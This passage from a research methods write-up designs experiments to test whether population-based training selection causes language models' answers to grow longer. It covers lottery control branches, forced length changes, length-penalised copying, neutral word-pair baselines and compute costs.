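To test whether selection lengthens responses, researchers can restart the whole population from one checkpoint in several branches and train every branch the same way. In one branch, the program uses the selection score to decide which models to replace and which to copy. In the others, which serve as controls, it makes replacements at the same times but picks both the model to discard and the model to copy at random.

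For the eight models, copying by lot would raise the average by 27.5 tokens in expectation, because every model is equally likely to be copied. Individual lottery branches would vary around this figure with a standard deviation of about 35 tokens, so one branch isn't enough. For a single round, training the discarded models gives the expected value without a lottery. The lottery becomes useful over many rounds, when selection also affects which models are available to copy in the next round.

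An experiment with fruit flies shows why this control matters. In *Effects of microbial evolution dominate those of experimental host-mediated indirect selection*, Arora, Mars Brisbin and Mikheyev (2020) tried to breed communities of microbes that make flies develop faster. In each of four cycles, they passed on microbes from the vials where adult flies had emerged earliest, and added fresh eggs from the same inbred stock. By the last cycle, flies emerged 7.5 hours earlier on a sugar-free diet and 12.1 hours earlier on a high-sugar diet. But flies in the control lines, where the researchers chose vials at random, also emerged earlier, and selection made no detectable difference. Arora and colleagues conclude that the microbes were probably adapting to the food. Response length could likewise rise under random selection if training lengthened every model's answers.

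Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities*, obtained the opposite result. They grew 29 communities of four bacterial species, rebuilt the next 29 from the ten that best broke down an industrial pollutant, and repeated this 18 times. In a control, they chose the ten communities at random. Selection worked, since the five best communities at the end broke down 73% of the pollutant, compared with 63% in the control and 62% at the start.

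The lottery couldn't show which species were responsible. Arias-Sánchez and colleagues grew the species alone and in combinations, and found that one species common among the winners contributed nothing to breaking down the pollutant. Another was almost useless alone but did very well with a particular partner. Long answers could also accompany success without contributing to it, so experiments on length itself have to follow the lottery.

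The lottery branch must match the real one in everything except how it chooses models. It needs the same number of replacements and the same random changes to settings. Its donors must also be of similar age, because the real program sometimes copies old checkpoints. A population with no copying is an easier but rougher control. Xu and colleagues ran one on the Nemotron tasks, where poorly performing learners changed their settings but never received another model's weights. This control averaged 52.19%, compared with 60.57% for the full method. Comparing the answer lengths of the two runs would also be useful, although models that are never copied stay more varied than models copied at random.

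Ruined models can make the comparison misleading. The real program replaces them, but a lottery may keep or copy them. If a few of them generate text up to the token limit, the lottery branch could have the longer average even though selection favours long answers among healthy models. Starting from well-tuned settings or excluding ruined models by a criterion chosen beforehand would reduce this problem. Less accurate models may also write more because they make more attempts at each problem, so the branches could differ in length only because they differ in accuracy.

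### Changing the length of the answers

If length is only a by-product of selection on other traits, shortening a model's answers should not lower its score. Researchers can test this on saved models without further training, but it is hard to change length without changing anything else.

The easiest method is to ask the model for shorter answers. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tried this in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* with seven small reasoning models on six sets of coding tasks. Asking for at most 8,000 tokens of reasoning had little effect on most models. Only OLMo3-7B exceeded that limit much less often, on 22% of tasks instead of 36%. Qwen3-32B lost 17 to 19 points of accuracy when told to be brief or to replace step-by-step reasoning with a few key considerations, but kept most of its accuracy when given a token limit. Instructions can evidently change how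 a model reasons as well as how much, so a test that relies on them should use several wordings.

Forcing the model to stop reasoning gives better control. The model reasons normally up to a set number of tokens, then the experimenter inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model must answer. CodeReason-7B, which often used up all 32,000 tokens without answering, gained almost 20 points this way. Twist and colleagues found repeating loops in 94% of the answers that ran out of tokens. An accuracy gain from a forced stop can therefore come from cutting loops short, so it doesn't by itself show that useful reasoning is too long.

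A simple limit on the whole response is riskier, because it can cut off the answer. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B grade-school mathematics problems with its reasoning mode on and a limit of 512 tokens. The model finished on 37.4% of the problems and got 99.0% of those right, but it got only 31.8% of the rest right, which the limit cut off, so its overall score was 56.9%. With reasoning mode off, it scored 93.1% under the same limit and used only 152 tokens on average. The low score with reasoning is therefore weak evidence about whether the problems require long answers. Nie and colleagues reduced the loss in accuracy by giving the final answer its own allowance of tokens, and a length experiment should do the same.

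The same token limit also affects some models more than others. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) imposed limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens on six models, and accuracy tended to fall less in models with concise reasoning. For PBT, it would be fairer to set the limit as a share of each model's usual length, for example 80%.

To reduce noise, *LLM Complexity* (2026) takes all the lengths for a problem from the same attempt. It generates one long piece of reasoning, cuts it at several points between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, and asks for an answer at each cut. But reasoning that was cut off differs from reasoning that the model planned to keep short. Training models under different length penalties avoids this problem. When *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* did so, accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length, in programming as well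 as mathematics. Such training is probably the best guide to what long-term selection for shorter answers would do, but it takes a lot of compute, with the slowest run in each setting using at least 576 GPU-hours.

Experiments that lengthen answers must choose what to add. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) sampled many answers to each problem from 25 models. They paired short and long answers from the same model that followed the same plan, where the longer one used at least 1.5 times as many tokens. For Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy correlated at −0.25 across ordinary samples, but there was almost no correlation once the plan was the same. Across 13 reasoning models outside the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, the longer answers were 0.5 points less accurate on competition mathematics. In the DeepSeek family they were 1.9 points more accurate. The extra tokens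 in that family's successful answers more often contained checks, while restating a point never helped.

Wang and Reid also rewrote reasoning in short and long versions with the same content and hid the numbers, so that the model had to recalculate them. The long versions usually gave a one-to-four-point advantage, but meaningless filler of the same length gave none. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that removing text can also help, since deleting failed attempts from models' reasoning substantially raised accuracy.

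These results suggest running at least two versions of the length test, one that adds or removes repetition and one that adds or removes checks. Wang and Reid's comparison uses answers with the same plan, so it would not detect selection for models that choose longer and better plans.

In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length was related to accuracy mainly on questions that a model solved some of the time. Accuracy was high on easy questions at almost any length, and low on the hardest questions at every length. A length test should therefore include enough puzzles that the models solve some of the time, but its average should give each puzzle the same weight as the selection score does, because that score determines which models the program copies.

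In the regression for the eight models, 100 extra tokens are associated with 1.67 more points of accuracy. To test whether the extra tokens cause that gain, each model can answer the 998 Enigmata test puzzles twice at its usual length and twice with 100 fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about half a point, which is small enough to distinguish 1.67 points from zero. Changing the length by 300 tokens would give a clearer signal, but the effect may not be linear over that range.

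Long answers also slow a model's training, which affects its score hours later and so can affect whether it is copied. Scoring the answers again doesn't capture this effect. To test for it, one could add delays to the training of a model with short answers, so that it trains as slowly as it would if its answers were 100 tokens longer. Any resulting loss of accuracy would come from lost training time, because the delays don't directly change the answers.

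### Copying by a length-adjusted score

The length test measures an effect within one model at one moment. A further branch can show whether the population still improves when longer answers no longer give a model a better chance of being copied. In this branch, the program subtracts a penalty for length from each model's selection score, as in covariant parsimony pressure, but leaves the training reward unchanged. With the penalty calculated earlier for the eight models, the program replaces models 2 and 4 with copies of models 5 and 7. The three ways of copying then compare as follows:

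| Copying | Selection term | Transmission bias | Change in average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| By accuracy | +75 | +35 | +110 |
| By length-adjusted score | +25 | +31.25 | +56.25 |
| By lot (expected) | 0 | +27.5 | +27.5 |

A single round cannot show whether length helps, because the adjusted scores would be the same either way. The branches with and without the length penalty need to be compared over later rounds. If accuracy rises as fast with the penalty as without it while answers stay shorter, the extra length wasn't necessary for the improvement. If accuracy rises more slowly with the penalty, longer answers may have been useful.

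This reading assumes that the population contains models that are both accurate and concise, or that training can produce them. If a high learning rate improves accuracy but always lengthens answers, a penalty on length also penalises that learning rate, and accuracy suffers even though the extra tokens contribute nothing. Because the penalty also brings scores closer together, experimenters should make the program carry out as many replacements in this branch as in the ordinary one.

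### Neutral traits as a baseline

Tracking traits that shouldn't affect success shows how much a trait can change merely because a successful family happens to have it. Mirmomeni and colleagues chose two instructions that do nothing in most parts of a program and tracked the difference between their frequencies. Selection might change the total number of do-nothing instructions in a program, but it shouldn't favour one of these two over the other. They left out a third such instruction because the ancestral program contained 85 copies of it, and selection was likely to reduce that number.

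One could track how often a language model writes "so" minus how often it writes "therefore" in its answers, both per thousand tokens. Ten such word pairs, fixed before the run, would give a rough baseline. To compare them with length, one divides each trait's selection term by the trait's standard deviation. If several word pairs then have selection terms as large as length's, shared ancestry or luck could easily explain the result for length too.

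Truly neutral traits are hard to find. The word "wait" would be a poor choice, because models often write it just before they correct themselves. A pair could also change for the same reason as length, for example if a high learning rate shifts the model's style. The baseline complements the permutation test because the test assumes that models are independent, whereas neutral traits are inherited through the same family tree as length.

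### Cost and what saved runs can show

The compute figures below are estimates based on the 2,112 GPU-hours of one eight-learner run on Enigmata and on the timings that Xu and colleagues report. A validation test of 458 answers typically takes less than about 1.6 GPU-hours, because it runs on four GPUs and fits into the 0.4 hours between tests, while the same GPUs are also training the model.

| Step | Estimated GPU-hours |
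|---|---|
| Train 20 discarded models for two hours each | 160 |
| Train all 82 discarded models for two hours each | 656 |
| Score eight models at five lengths, with 1,996 answers per model and length | up to 280 |
| Run one branch of eight models for six hours | 192 |
| Run one branch for the full 66 hours | 2,112 |
| Track neutral traits in saved answers | almost none |

A modest version would start with one full run and restart it from four saved points. Each point would have three six-hour branches, one for each copying rule. With the length test and 20 discarded models, this would take about 4,900 GPU-hours, 2.3 times as many as the original run. At the run's average rate, each branch would have seven or eight replacements. This study could detect a large effect, but its results would apply to only one population. Running ten full populations under each of the three copying rules would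 support a much more general conclusion and take about 63,000 GPU-hours.

A sensible first experiment would reuse existing runs. If the saved checkpoints are still available, generating 200 answers from every donor and every discarded model in the 82 replacements would take at most about 115 GPU-hours and provide enough data to calculate the selection term for the whole run. The checkpoints would also show whether the discarded models' answers were already getting longer before the program stopped them, which gives a rough estimate of δ.

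The logs can also be used to check whether individual decisions would have been different under other conditions. One can repeat each decision with the scores from the 998 test puzzles to find replacements that were probably due to luck in the validation test. One can also compare models after equal numbers of updates instead of equal running time. If models with short answers would then have been copied less often, their speed probably helped them. But finding out how the population would have developed after a different decision requires new training.

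### Reading the results

Each pattern below is what we would expect if a single explanation accounted for the growth in length. A real run will probably show a mixture. For example, responses may lengthen in both the score-based and lottery branches, but more in the score-based one, which would suggest that training and selection both contribute.

| Explanation | Copying by score compared with copying by lot | Accuracy when only length changes | Copying by length-adjusted score | Neutral traits |
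|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected because length helps | Answers consistently lengthen more when copying is by score | Falls when useful reasoning is removed, and may rise when it is added | Answers lengthen less, and accuracy improves more slowly | Smaller selection terms than length |
| Carried along as a by-product | Answers consistently lengthen more when copying is by score | Hardly changes | Answers lengthen less, and accuracy can keep improving if concise, accurate models exist | Usually smaller selection terms than length |
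| Produced by training | Answers lengthen about equally in both | May or may not change | Answers still lengthen, unless the penalty is large enough to offset training | No particular pattern |
| Chance | The difference changes sign between populations | May or may not change | No consistent difference in accuracy | Selection terms often as large as that of length |
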